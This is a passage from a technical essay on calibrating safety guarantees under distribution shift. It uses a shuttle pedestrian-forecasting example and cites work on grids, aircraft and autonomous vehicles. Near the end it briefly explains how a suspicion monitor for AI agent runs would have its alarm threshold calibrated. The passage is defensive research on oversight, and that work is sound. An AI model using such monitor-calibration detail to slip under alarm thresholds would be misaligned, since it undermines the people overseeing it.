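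The method of Christensen and colleagues has this limit because it merges repeated records before drawing the boundary and keeps the counts only as supporting evidence. A condition seen once is therefore as much a part of the domain as one seen 10,000 times. They state that their framework does not establish detection of distribution shift. A monitor that checks only the inputs would also miss a conditional shift, such as the one that follows the town's new priority rule.

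Supporters of this approach can still reduce their dependence on frequencies. They could narrow the ODD so that the shuttle does not run while pupils are walking to school. They could also calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of case. If adults and children each have their own 1% bound, the proportion of children no longer matters, although the proportion of toddlers among the children still does.

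Setting a separate threshold for each kind of case takes a lot of data, because each threshold needs at least 99 calibration cases at alpha = 0.01. The road-sign example in AMLAS varies six features (rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign), with three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations. If all of them were possible, calibrating each one separately would take at least 171,072 images of a single type of sign.

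## The view that a safety case should claim a bounded mismatch

A safety case built on a specification claims that calibration and deployment match, which is false if the proportions differ at all. Many statisticians would prefer that the safety case make a weaker claim, stating a limit on how far deployment may differ from calibration. It would then lower the coverage bound by the most that a difference of that size could reduce coverage.

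Results on image benchmarks support this view. Researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two well-known collections of labelled photographs, by carefully following the original written procedure. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) set thresholds on the original photographs and applied them to the new ones. Prediction sets covered 88% of cases on CIFAR-10, against a target of 95%, and 80% on ImageNet, against a target of 90%. Even with the same procedure, the miss rate at least doubled on both.

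### Adding an allowance for the difference

The simplest limit uses total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. Suppose the calibration scores are independent draws from one distribution, and the new score is drawn independently from another at distance d or less. For any threshold, the new score's probability of exceeding it is at most d higher than that of a fresh draw from the calibration distribution. Averaged over calibration sets, a fresh draw exceeds the threshold with probability at most alpha, so the new score exceeds it with probability at most alpha + d, and coverage is at least 1 − alpha − d.

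With alpha = 0.01 and d = 0.05, subtracting d lowers the guarantee from 99% to 94%. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses the same subtraction to predict whether an autonomous system will violate a formal requirement. It limits the mismatch between whole trajectories of the system, which also limits the mismatch between scores, because scores computed from two sets of trajectories can't differ more than the trajectories do.

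An engineer can sometimes recover the lost coverage by calibrating to a smaller alpha. If d is 0.005, calibrating at alpha = 0.005 restores the 99% guarantee, and the threshold becomes the 995th smallest of 999 scores instead of the 990th. But if d is 0.05, it is five times the allowed 1% error rate, and no threshold can restore the guarantee, because the extra 5% of cases might have arbitrarily large scores.

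The allowance can also be far too pessimistic. When children go from 5% of the shuttle's encounters in August to 30% in term time, the two populations are 0.25 apart, so the formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the miss rate. The actual rate in the example was 3.5%. The bound is so much higher because it has to hold even if the circle misses every additional child.

The distance is smaller when measured between scores instead of people, because many children move as predictably as adults. If the scores of children and adults are 0.4 apart, the August and term-time scores are 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 apart, and the limit on the miss rate falls to 11%.

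### The coverage-gap theorem

This derivation assumes that all the calibration cases come from one distribution, but a log that covers many months may drift. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a bound that makes no assumption about how the cases are distributed or how they depend on each other:

coverage ≥ 1 − alpha − Σ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)), summed over i = 1, …, n.

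The sum is the most coverage that the mismatch can cost, and its terms have these meanings:

- Z is the list of n calibration cases followed by the new case.
- Zⁱ is the same list after the new case and calibration case i have swapped places.
- R(Z) and R(Zⁱ) are the lists of scores computed from Z and Zⁱ.
- d_TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of those two lists. For exchangeable cases a swap changes nothing, so every distance is zero and the full guarantee returns.
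- w̃ᵢ is the weight of case i after scaling. The engineer fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each case in advance, and w̃ᵢ is wᵢ divided by 1 plus the sum of all the weights. In ordinary conformal prediction every wᵢ is 1, so each w̃ᵢ is 1/(n + 1).

The theorem's generality weakens its guarantee. A swap puts a deployment case among the calibration cases and a calibration case in the last position, so it changes two entries in the list. For independent cases at distance d, Barber and colleagues show that the original and swapped lists are at most 2d − d² apart. When d = 0.05, this bound is 0.0975, so the theorem guarantees only about 89% coverage, compared with 94% from the simpler argument. The simpler argument is therefore the better choice when the calibration cases come from one distribution.

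The weights are useful when older cases are less relevant. Suppose each step back in time adds at most ε to the distance from the new case. If each case gets r times the weight of the next newer one, where r is below 1, then the coverage gap is at most 2ε/(1 − r). On Australian electricity data, weights with r = 0.99 raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%, when the target was 90%.

The same weights fail for a 99% target. They add up to less than 99 however long the log is, so the new case always has more than 1% of the total weight, and the procedure returns the set of all possible answers. Setting r = 0.998 fixes this if the log is long enough, but makes the limit on the gap five times larger. With ε = 0.00001, the limit rises from 0.2 percentage points to 1 percentage point, which equals alpha.

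The bound can be small even when the data are clearly not exchangeable. In an example from Barber and colleagues, each outcome is 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 alternates between slightly above and slightly below one half. If it alternates between 50.1% and 49.9%, a test with enough data would almost certainly detect the pattern, yet the coverage gap is at most 0.4 percentage points. Evidence against exact exchangeability therefore doesn't show that a coverage bound is badly wrong.

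*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem from misses to any bounded loss that shrinks as the prediction set grows. The penalty is the same sum multiplied by the range of the loss. For the shuttle, the loss might be the distance by which a person lies outside the circle, capped at 10 metres. A sum of 0.01 could then raise the guaranteed average by as much as 10 centimetres.

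### Limiting how much more common a case can become

An engineer can instead limit a ratio. Let pᵢ be the share of kind i among calibration cases, qᵢ its share in deployment and mᵢ its miss rate at a given threshold. If no kind is more than S times as common in deployment and the miss rate within each kind stays the same, then

Σ qᵢmᵢ ≤ S · Σ pᵢmᵢ.

The sum on the right is the miss rate in the calibration population, which averages at most alpha over calibration sets. The miss rate in deployment therefore averages at most S × alpha.

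For the change from August to term time, S is 6 and the limit is 6%, which is much closer to the actual 3.5% than the 26% limit from total variation. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% despite the change, the engineer can calibrate at alpha = 1/600. This takes at least 599 cases, and with 999 cases the threshold is the largest score in the set. The engineer can always compensate for a larger ratio with a larger calibration set, though the circle becomes wider. But no amount of calibration data can compensate for an additive allowance larger than the target miss rate.

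However, the ratio is infinite for any kind missing from the calibration population. If 0.1% of the shuttle's encounters are of a new kind and nothing else changes, the ratio argument gives no limit, while the additive one gives 1.1%. The two arguments can be combined. Suppose new kinds make up at most 0.2% of encounters, and among the remaining encounters no kind is more than twice as common as in calibration. Calibrating at alpha = 0.004, which sets the threshold at the 996th smallest of 999 scores, then limits the miss rate to 2 × 0.4% + 0.2%, or 1%.

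### Bishop and Povyakalo's example

Bishop and Povyakalo derived a similar ratio for software that has passed all its tests. The table gives the full figures for their example, in which the software has passed 3,000 tests without failure and a rarely tested class is much more common than expected.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share of demands after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
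| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% |

The change raises the 95% bound on the failure probability from about 0.001 to about 0.040. This bound is the highest overall failure probability that would still leave a 5% chance of passing every test. In the worst case, all the failures are in class 3, which has the fewest tests relative to its share of demands. Software that fails on 39% of class 3 demands would have about a 5% chance of passing all six class 3 tests. Class 3 makes up 10.2% of demands, so the overall failure probability would be 0.102 × 0.39, or about 0.040.

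Bishop and Povyakalo also give a formula simple enough to apply by hand. The bound is at most the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ multiplied by ln 20, where pᵢ is the share of demands in class i and nᵢ is the number of tests in that class. For class 3 this gives 0.102/6 × 3.0, or 0.051, which is S = 51 times the original bound because the class has become 51 times as common. The formula somewhat overstates the true bound because there are only six tests, but this errs on the safe side. An earlier formula by another researcher gives about 0.002, a twentieth of the correct value.

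The factor of 51 can be read as the mismatch reducing 3,000 tests to the equivalent of 59. To restore the original bound of 0.001, the tester adds 300 tests to each class (the possible change in share, 0.1, times 3,000), for 4,500 in all. The bound then holds as long as no class's share of all demands rises by more than 0.1. A tester who knows only that no class makes up more than half of demands would need about 1,500 tests in each class, or 7,500 in all.

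The idea of testing so that the profile matters less is older. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, considered a small program with two equally long branches. If 99% of test runs take one branch and operation then uses both equally, his bound on the failure rate rises by a factor of 17. If the tests use both branches equally, the bound stays the same whichever branch is used more in operation. But he assumed that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its section of code runs, and he found that loops and linked decisions make perfectly balanced testing unlikely in real programs.

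### Known shifts and weighted calibration

A limit on the mismatch has to cover the worst change of a given size. An engineer who knows what the change will be can do better by reweighting the calibration scores. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proved in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) that this restores the full 1 − alpha guarantee. The weights are ratios of frequencies, such as the 6 for each child in term time.

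The new case also takes a share of the total weight, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite. With 50 children and 949 adults in the calibration set, a new child has about 0.6% of the weight, which is below alpha, so the circle stays finite. If children made up 60% of encounters, each would have a weight of 12, or about 1.2% of the total. That is above alpha, so the method would return every possible position whenever the shuttle met a child.

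Reweighting also makes the threshold vary more from one calibration set to another. A standard rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. For the 999 encounters, the effective size is only about 430 after the engineer reweights them for term time.

The guarantee requires that the outcome for a given input has the same distribution in deployment as in calibration, that every kind of input in deployment can also occur in calibration, and that the weights are correct. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest estimating unknown weights by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs and converting its predicted probabilities into odds. This worked in their experiments on aircraft-wing noise, where each case had five input variables. Cauchois and colleagues think estimating the weights is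 probably impossible when inputs have very many variables, as camera images do.

A safety case that relies on estimated weights also has to allow for error in them. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that no method can guarantee coverage from a finite sample with prediction sets of finite size, unless the user knows either the shift or how outcomes depend on inputs. Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, reach a similar conclusion and offer a guarantee that holds only as the sample grows without limit. If the engineer assumes 30% children and the true share is 40%, no group is more than 4/3 times as common as assumed, so the miss rate is at most 1.33% instead of 1%.

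*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) describes all these methods in a single framework. Each method takes part of the information about the data as known and assumes a probability distribution for the rest. Ordinary conformal prediction takes the cases as known, but not their order, and assumes that every order is equally probable. The weighted version assumes that some orders are more probable than others, as set by the weights. Reweighting thus replaces the assumption of exchangeability with an assumption about the weights, which the safety case has to defend.

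### Protection against any shift of a given size

When the engineer can limit the size of a shift but not its direction, the method of Cauchois and colleagues sets a single threshold for all distributions within a chosen radius of the calibration distribution. They define the radius with an f-divergence, which measures how far the ratio between two distributions' probabilities is from 1. One f-divergence is half the average squared difference between that ratio and 1.

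The worst distribution within the radius moves as much probability as it can onto the high scores. Cauchois and colleagues show that guarding against it only requires a higher-ranked threshold. For the measure just described and a radius ρ, the method replaces the 1 − alpha level with the level β that satisfies

β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)) = 1 − alpha.

At alpha = 0.01, a radius of 0.01 gives a level of about 99.7%, and the threshold becomes the 998th smallest of 999 scores. The shuttle's change from August to term time is much larger, with a divergence of about 0.66. Guarding against every shift of that size requires a level of about 99.993% and more than 13,000 calibration cases, whereas the ratio argument needed 599 for the same change.

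The guarantee holds if the calibration scores are independent draws from one distribution and the true divergence is no larger than the radius. Coverage degrades gradually if the divergence is somewhat larger. Because the method works on scores, it can protect against both covariate and conditional shifts. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises the method for treating the two shifts alike, and proposes one that handles them separately and uses the data more efficiently.

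Cauchois and colleagues suggest searching the calibration data for regions of the input space with unusually high scores, then choosing a radius large enough to cover them. They reason that future data could shift at least as much as the existing data vary. On the rebuilt image test sets, this consistently raised coverage without making the prediction sets much larger than the ordinary ones. But they call the procedure heuristic and say the most glaring open question is what level of robustness is right. A safety case could cite the search as a reason for choosing a radius, but not as proof that the radius is large enough, because the search cannot account for conditions that never occurred during calibration.

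### Where the number comes from

Each of these methods needs a distance, a ratio, a radius or a set of weights that cannot be determined from calibration data alone. The shuttle's 999 August scores would be the same whether children later made up 30% or 60% of term-time encounters. Farinhas and colleagues note that the distance in the coverage-gap theorem is typically unknown, though in some settings an engineer can estimate or limit it. Barber and colleagues say that choosing sensible weights requires only a rough idea of how the data change, for instance that recent cases are more relevant. That may be enough to improve a forecast, but an assessor also needs to know how many percentage points to subtract from the guarantee.

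Inputs from deployment supply part of the answer, since they show which cases occur and how often. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) develops a bound on the loss of coverage for deployment data that lack outcomes. The bound depends on how far the scores would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. However, it limits the loss averaged over all values of alpha from 0 to 1. That average can be small even when the loss is serious at alpha = 0.01, the value the safety case uses.

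If the engineer also has true outcomes from deployment, the argument risks becoming circular. At a given threshold, only the difference between the two miss rates matters. For the shuttle this was 2.5 percentage points, and an engineer who already knew that would not need the theorem. The safety case therefore has to rest on something easier to establish in advance, such as the shares of adults and children, which gives a looser bound.

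The best reply is that people can dispute a numerical margin and design for it. Suppose the safety case claims that no kind of encounter will be more than twice as common as in calibration. A reviewer with the local school's enrolment figures can show that this is false. An operator can count the children each week and withdraw the shuttle when their share reaches the limit. A designer can allow for a larger ratio by widening the circle or collecting more data, and can calculate beforehand how much of either is needed. If the safety case claims only that the August data are representative, it gives no limit to design for, and nobody can say how many children would refute it.

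This improves the claim, but the number still needs evidence. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of encounters are of a new kind, the engineer needs a random sample of about 1,500 encounters in service, none of them of a new kind. For an allowance of 1 in 10,000, the sample has to be about 30,000. Each sample describes only the months in which the engineer collected it, so a limit for the following year also depends on a judgement about what could change in the precinct.

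## The view that no domain description is enough

Whether a safety case claims a match or a bounded mismatch, it relies on a list of the kinds of case in the domain, such as adults and children on clear streets. Sceptics doubt that such a description, however detailed, can show that the next cases will resemble the calibration set. Hardly anyone disputes that a safety claim has to name its domain. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the domain specification as part of the claim and calls for more evidence before anyone extends the claim to other users or conditions.

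### Human descriptions and model errors

An ODD for a car lists things that matter to people, such as road layout, signs and weather. A neural network receives arrays of numbers, and its errors may follow patterns that no item on the list captures. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, conclude that the domain people describe differs fundamentally from the one in which the model works. Fog may trouble a human driver but not the network, and street art on a building can lead a network to report a bus. They argue that refining the ODD or adding unusual test cases will at best close a few more gaps and may create false confidence.

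An experiment on runway detection supports this view. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their ODD includes a cone of normal approach paths, with limits on the aircraft's position and tilt. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. A monitor rejected the images taken from outside the cone, about a fifth of the total. The network was wrong on 22% of the rejected images and 19.6% of the accepted ones, so being outside the cone barely predicted errors. The data set has no weather records, and a monitor that checked more of the ODD might have done better. But when Dario and colleagues added heavy random noise to the same images, the network was wrong on 82% of them, although the aircraft's position and tilt had not changed.

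An unlisted feature can undermine a coverage bound in the same way. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, tested a public image classifier on 202,599 photographs of faces. It failed to report a person in 5.6% of the photographs overall, but in 69% of those showing women in hats, which made up only 1.5% of the set. If women in hats made up 10% of the photographs in service, and the error rate within each group stayed the same, the overall error rate would roughly double, to 11%, even with the same mix of ages and genders as in the test set.

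Ryan and McDermid's remedy is to probe the trained model to find where it performs well, then use the result for hazard analysis and monitoring. They are unsure how feasible this is, because someone has to translate the model's internal patterns into terms engineers can use, and retraining may change those patterns.

Gannamaneni and colleagues do such probing by having a second AI model label each image with attributes from a predefined list, then searching for combinations of attributes with unusually high error rates. This is how they found the high error rate for women in hats. However, the labels are unreliable. The rate appeared to be 38% with the automatic labels, and a statistical correction raised the estimate to 61%. The search also can't find a weakness that involves an attribute missing from the list.

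Other methods need no list, because they group images that have similar representations inside a network. One such method produced a group of 4,050 images with an error rate of 92%, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found it hard to tell what set those images apart. An engineer could still count the service images that fall into such a group, but predicting how that count will change is much harder if nobody can describe the group.

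Ryan and McDermid's argument is most damaging to calibration sets that engineers have assembled to match a list of features. A large random sample of encounters from the service itself will contain hats, camera noise and other unlisted features in about the right proportions, even if nobody has thought of them. The objection therefore does not apply to a coverage bound based on such a sample, for the period the sample covers.

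### Distributions for open-ended use

To extend the bound beyond that period, the safety case needs an account of how future cases will arise. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that such an account is usually missing for open-ended conversations with a language model. The next message depends on the user's choices, the model's earlier replies, the interface and the task. Defining a probability distribution over all possible messages does not show that future messages will follow it, and past conversations alone cannot identify the process that will produce the next ones. Mukundan and colleagues conclude that where developers cannot justify the connection to future conversations, an average benchmark score does not guarantee performance in the intended use.

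The same problem affects more ordinary data sets. A million encounters recorded in August could not show whether the shuttle's mix of pedestrians will change on 1 September, but the school calendar could. Mukundan and colleagues say that neither size nor demographic balance can establish that a data set is representative. They cite a 2018 study in which pneumonia detection accuracy varied between hospitals and the models seemed to exploit hospital-specific information.

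Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, raises a similar doubt about safety cases in general. The usual definition of a safety case refers to "a given operating environment". In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) asks whether this definition is broken, because real environments change and nobody can define them completely.

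Mukundan and colleagues leave room for some probabilistic claims. They accept that a bounded workflow may allow a defensible model of the inputs if the developer fixes the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions and connects the tests to those limits. In other cases, they recommend narrower claims based on scenario tests. A shuttle on a fixed route is much closer to a bounded workflow than a general chatbot is, because a chatbot's users may change what they ask as they learn what it can do.

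### Operational design domains derived from data

If people can't write an adequate description, engineers could define the domain from operating records. Christensen and colleagues do this by drawing a boundary around recorded conditions. They applied their method to two neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. The records contained 622,110 distinct states for the first network and 385,925 for the second.

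Experts had already specified an ODD for each network, so Christensen and colleagues could use a million artificial test points to compare the specified ODDs with the derived domains. With a 10% limit on false refusals, more than 99% of the points that the derived domains accepted were inside the specified ODDs. But the derived domains accepted only 59% of the points inside the first network's specified ODD and 46% of those inside the second's, because the recorded flights didn't cover large parts of these ODDs.

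A derived ODD is representative by construction, but only in a narrow sense. If the engineer draws the boundary around one random part of the records and calibrates on the rest, the calibration set will match the domain's data apart from chance differences. This match holds whether or not future operation resembles the records, so on Bloomfield and Rushby's measure it provides no evidence about future operation. The safety case still has to show that future flights will resemble the recorded ones.

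Christensen and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Their derived domain shows where data are dense, not where the system is safe, and an unsafe condition in the records stays inside the boundary. Their validation points came from the same processes as the records, so the validation did not test what happens when operation differs from development.

A derived domain does offer one useful check on whether operation matches the records. If the monitor is expected to refuse 1% of conditions but refuses 5% during its first month of service, operation probably differs from the records. A refusal rate of 1% is weaker evidence that they match, because the mix of cases inside the boundary can change without affecting the rate.

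### Systems that change their own inputs

Deployment can change the cases a system meets. Suppose the shuttle's engineers widen the circle around each forecast position. The shuttle now stops more readily, pedestrians learn that it will give way, and more of them step out in front of it. The wider circle has changed the pedestrian behaviour that the engineers used to calibrate it.

In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) measured an effect of this kind in simulated power grids. Grid operators have to keep the network secure against the loss of any single line. Simulating every possible outage in full takes too long, so operators use a quick score to estimate how badly each outage would overload the remaining lines, and they skip the full simulation for outages with low scores. Manoharan used historical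 data to set the threshold for skipping, so that at most 15% of the skipped outages would cause an overload.

Manoharan then replaced the historical operating policy with a controller that minimised generating costs and ignored possible outages. On a 300-node test grid, the share of all outages that would cause an overload rose from 30% to 61%. Among skipped outages, the share reached 16.6%, only slightly over the limit. The same kind of threshold failed much more severely on a 1,354-node grid, where 67% of skipped outages would have caused an overload. However, Manoharan produced the shift in that test by changing electricity demand, so the result shows how fragile a historical threshold can be, but not that a controller would cause such a large failure.

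The score no longer worked on the larger grid. Under heavy load, it predicted no overload for 97% of the outages that would cause one, so no threshold could separate them from the safe outages. Even with the threshold adjusted as outcomes came in, about half of the skipped outages were unsafe.

Manoharan therefore proposes drawing a fresh sample each time the controller chooses a new operating point:

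1. Compute the quick score for every possible outage.
2. Draw a random sample of outages, ignoring their scores, and simulate each one in full.
3. Starting with the strictest threshold, raise it one step at a time while the sampled outages below it show, with 90% confidence, that at most 15% of all outages below it would cause an overload. Stop at the first threshold that fails.
4. Simulate every outage above the chosen threshold and skip the unsampled ones below it.

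The list of outages is fixed and the engineer creates the randomness by sampling from it, so the guarantee does not depend on history or on the quality of the score. A poor score only increases the number of simulations needed. In the test with the new controller, 4.3% of the skipped outages would have caused an overload, but the method needed 84% of the simulations in a full check. On the larger grid, the figures were 1.1% and 47%.

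Stricter limits require larger samples. Even if no sampled outage causes an overload, 90% confidence requires a sample of 15 outages for a 15% limit and 230 for a 1% limit. The smallest test grid has only 173 possible outages at each operating point, so the method must simulate all of them to support a 1% limit.

A power grid suits this approach because the operator has a complete list of outages before acting and can calculate the result of each one. Nobody has a list of the people the shuttle will meet tomorrow. Its engineers could audit a random sample of last week's encounters and reset the threshold, so they no longer relied on August data. They would still be assuming that encounters change little from week to week, even in response to the new threshold. This assumption is much weaker than one about a whole year, and they can test it every week.

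### Heavy-tailed surprises

Even a weekly audit will contain few of the rarest events. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a heavy tail of surprises could prevent developers from reaching acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. In a heavy tail, each kind of event is very unlikely, but there are so many kinds that together they make up a substantial part of the risk.

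*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) gives an example in which a vehicle meets one unsafe surprise per million miles and its developers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each occurs about ten times, and with luck the developers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, only about 1% of them occur during the tests. Fixing all of those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

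A longer ODD would not necessarily help, because familiar things can combine in unexpected ways. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. An ODD that lists people, poles and stop signs may still not distinguish these two cases.

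Heavy tails do not directly invalidate a coverage bound. Each of Koopman's two test programmes would record about 1,000 surprises, enough to estimate the overall rate of surprises to within about 6%. If conditions stayed the same and the developers changed nothing, the rate over the next billion miles would be about the same, even if nearly every surprise was new. A coverage bound also concerns a rate, the rate of misses, and under exchangeability it holds even when the next miss is of a kind nobody has seen before.

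This view weakens the evidence for exchangeability. No catalogue of cases could be complete, and a developer moving to a new city could not feasibly collect a sample large enough to show that its rare events resemble those in the old one. A bound also counts every miss equally, whereas Koopman stresses that a rare event can matter a great deal if it is severe. The shuttle's 999 encounters contain almost no information about events that happen once in a million encounters.

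It is less clear how heavy the tail is. Koopman's 2018 slides put a question mark after the phrase "heavy tail distribution". *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) reported that nobody had defined the long-tail problem or analysed its properties, and attributed the problem to the rarity of dangerous events in environments with very many variables. Test logs can help answer this, because with 100 kinds of surprise, almost every kind in the log would appear several times, while with 100,000, nearly all would appear only once. The result depends on how finely engineers divide surprises into kinds.

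Robotaxi companies use remote staff to help with situations their vehicles cannot handle. Koopman considers this necessary for general robotaxi service at present, but he points out that the vehicle has to recognise when it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The remote assistant then needs enough information, time and control to resolve the problem, and may still make a mistake. A safety case that relies on remote help has to claim that the vehicle will request help in time, instead of claiming that the calibration set contains every kind of surprise. The evidence for this claim has to include surprises the developers did not foresee.

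## What counts as one exchangeable case

Each of the three views depends on a count of cases, and engineers can count the same log in several ways. A log of 100 shuttle drives with 100 camera frames per drive contains 100 cases if each drive is a case, or 10,000 if each frame is. The unit of exchangeability is whatever the engineer counts as one case. The ranking argument behind a coverage bound works only if a new unit is equally likely to take any rank among the old ones.

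Frames from one drive share the weather, the dirt on the lens and many of the pedestrians. In an agent run, a language model carries out a task through a series of steps, which share the task and any mistake the model made early on. The turns of a conversation share a user and a subject.

*Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) gives a simple model in which each score is the sum of a part common to the whole group and a part of its own. Such scores are exchangeable but not independent. If the group is the frames from one drive, a frame from tomorrow's drive has a different common part, so it is not exchangeable with today's frames. Suppose an engineer calibrates on 999 frames from one drive, and the common part varies far more between drives than the individual parts do. Half the time, tomorrow's common part is larger than today's, and the new frame's score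 then exceeds nearly all the old ones. As a result, a threshold with a nominal coverage of 99% covers a new frame only about 50% of the time.

### The design effect

Using many drives reduces this problem, but 10,000 frames from 100 drives still contain less information than 10,000 independent frames. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. For groups of m cases each, it is

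1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two cases in the same group. If ρ is 0.3 for failures in the recorded drives, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. Dividing 10,000 by 30.7 gives an effective sample of about 326 frames.

Suppose the log contains no failures at all. With n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3/n, which gives three different answers for the same log:

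| How the engineer counts | Cases | Approximate 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Frames, taken as independent | 10,000 | 0.03% of frames |
| Frames, corrected for correlation | 326 | 0.92% of frames |
| Whole drives | 100 | 3% of drives |

The middle figure is a rough approximation, but it is about right for one plausible pattern of failures. Suppose low sun makes a few drives bad, and the camera system fails on 30% of the frames in those drives and on none in the others. The correlation is then close to 0.3. A hundred drives with no failures limit the share of bad drives to about 3%, and the share of failed frames to 0.3 × 3%, or 0.9%. Other patterns with the same correlation give different limits.

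The engineer also cannot estimate how strongly failures correlate from a log without failures. They would have to estimate the 0.3 from something measurable, such as the correlation between ordinary errors, but rare large errors may cluster more. Counting whole drives avoids this problem if the drives are independent. Every failed frame belongs to a failed drive, so if all drives are equally long, the 3% limit also applies to frames.

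Correlation makes a calibrated threshold less reliable too. With 10,000 independent frames and a 1% target, the threshold's true miss rate has a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. A design effect of 30.7 raises this to about 0.55 points, so a true miss rate of 1.5% would not be unusual.

### How the unit changes the claim

The choice of unit also determines what a claim in the safety case means. If 1,000 drives of 100 frames each contain 300 failed frames, the system fails on 0.3% of frames. Counting a drive as failed if it contains any failed frame, the failure rate per drive is 1% if all 300 are in ten drives, and 30% if each is in a different drive. The rate per passenger can differ from both. If each drive has an independent 1% chance of failing and each passenger takes ten drives, nearly 10% of passengers experience at least one failure.

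The right unit depends on what causes harm. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a report for the European Space Agency, considers a spacecraft program that can fail for several frames in a row. If each failed frame loses one photograph, the operator needs the average failure rate per frame. If the first failure ends the mission, the operator needs to know how often a burst of failures begins. If the craft can survive a short burst, the operator needs both the frequency and the length of the bursts.

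Converting a rate per step into a rate per run requires knowing how failures cluster within runs. An agent that fails independently on 1% of steps fails at least once in 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, of its 50-step runs. With the same rate per step, the figure is 50% if no two failures share a run, and 1% if every run with a failure fails at all 50 steps. To guarantee at most 1% per run without knowing the pattern, the engineer would have to divide that 1% among the 50 steps and calibrate at alpha = 0.0002, which takes at least 4,999 exchangeable cases for each step position.

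Littlewood and Strigini describe how positive correlation among tests makes the estimated failure probability per run too optimistic, while positive correlation in operation makes a prediction of failure-free service too pessimistic if the analyst assumes independence. When both are present, the prediction can err in either direction.

### Choosing a run

IEC 61508 requires independent test runs, but engineers have to decide where one run ends and the next begins. Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing a period long enough that successive runs are independent in real operation. If a spacecraft's operations depend strongly on each other, one test run should be a whole mission, or a mission phase if the phases are independent.

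Shorter runs can fail together for several reasons. A failure may corrupt data that the next run uses. An overloaded computer is likely to stay overloaded. In a control system, the inputs change gradually, so once they enter a region where the software fails, the next frame is probably in that region too. Resetting the software between runs clears the corrupted data but can make the tests unrealistic, because software in service would carry its earlier state forward.

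The longer each run is, the fewer runs the engineer gets. Littlewood and Strigini warn that if some missions have a high failure rate and others a low one, a few long tests might by chance all come from the same kind of mission.

Their example of a telephone switch shows how an engineer might defend a shorter unit. Calls are not independent, because each one changes the switch's records and an emergency can send many calls to the same area. But most effects of a call are brief, so two calls far apart in time should fail almost independently. Testers can represent emergencies with separate operational profiles. These simplifications greatly reduce testing effort, but each is an assumption about the switch that needs support from experiments or inspection of the design.

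### One score per run

Conformal prediction can use a whole run as one case if the engineer reduces the run to one score. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) does this for a simulated vehicle that steers around obstacles using noisy position measurements. Each run's score is the largest gap between the vehicle's estimated state and its true state at any sampled moment. With 500 runs and alpha = 0.05, the threshold is the 476th smallest score.

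With probability at least 95%, the gap in a new run stays within this threshold at every sampled moment, so the engineer doesn't need to multiply a per-step rate by the number of steps. Errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, because only the runs have to be exchangeable. A separate limit on how fast the error can grow covers the time between samples.

The shuttle's safety margin already uses a score of this kind, treating each encounter as one run. For an agent, the score might come from a monitor that rates how suspicious each action is. To catch 99% of harmful runs, the engineer would take the highest rating from each of at least 99 known harmful runs and set the alarm threshold low enough to catch the required share of them.

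Scoring a run by its worst error has two drawbacks. The worst error is larger than a typical error, so the threshold is wider. The worst error also depends on the length of the run, because 50 steps offer more chances for a large error than 10, so an engineer who calibrates on 10-step tasks cannot apply the bound to 50-step tasks.

The calibration runs must also include the safeguard that uses the threshold, because an alarm that stops an agent changes the rest of the run. Jahanshahi and Chen generated their calibration runs with the same controller and safety filter as in operation, and their procedure repeats the calibration until the threshold converges.

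### Conformal prediction for grouped data

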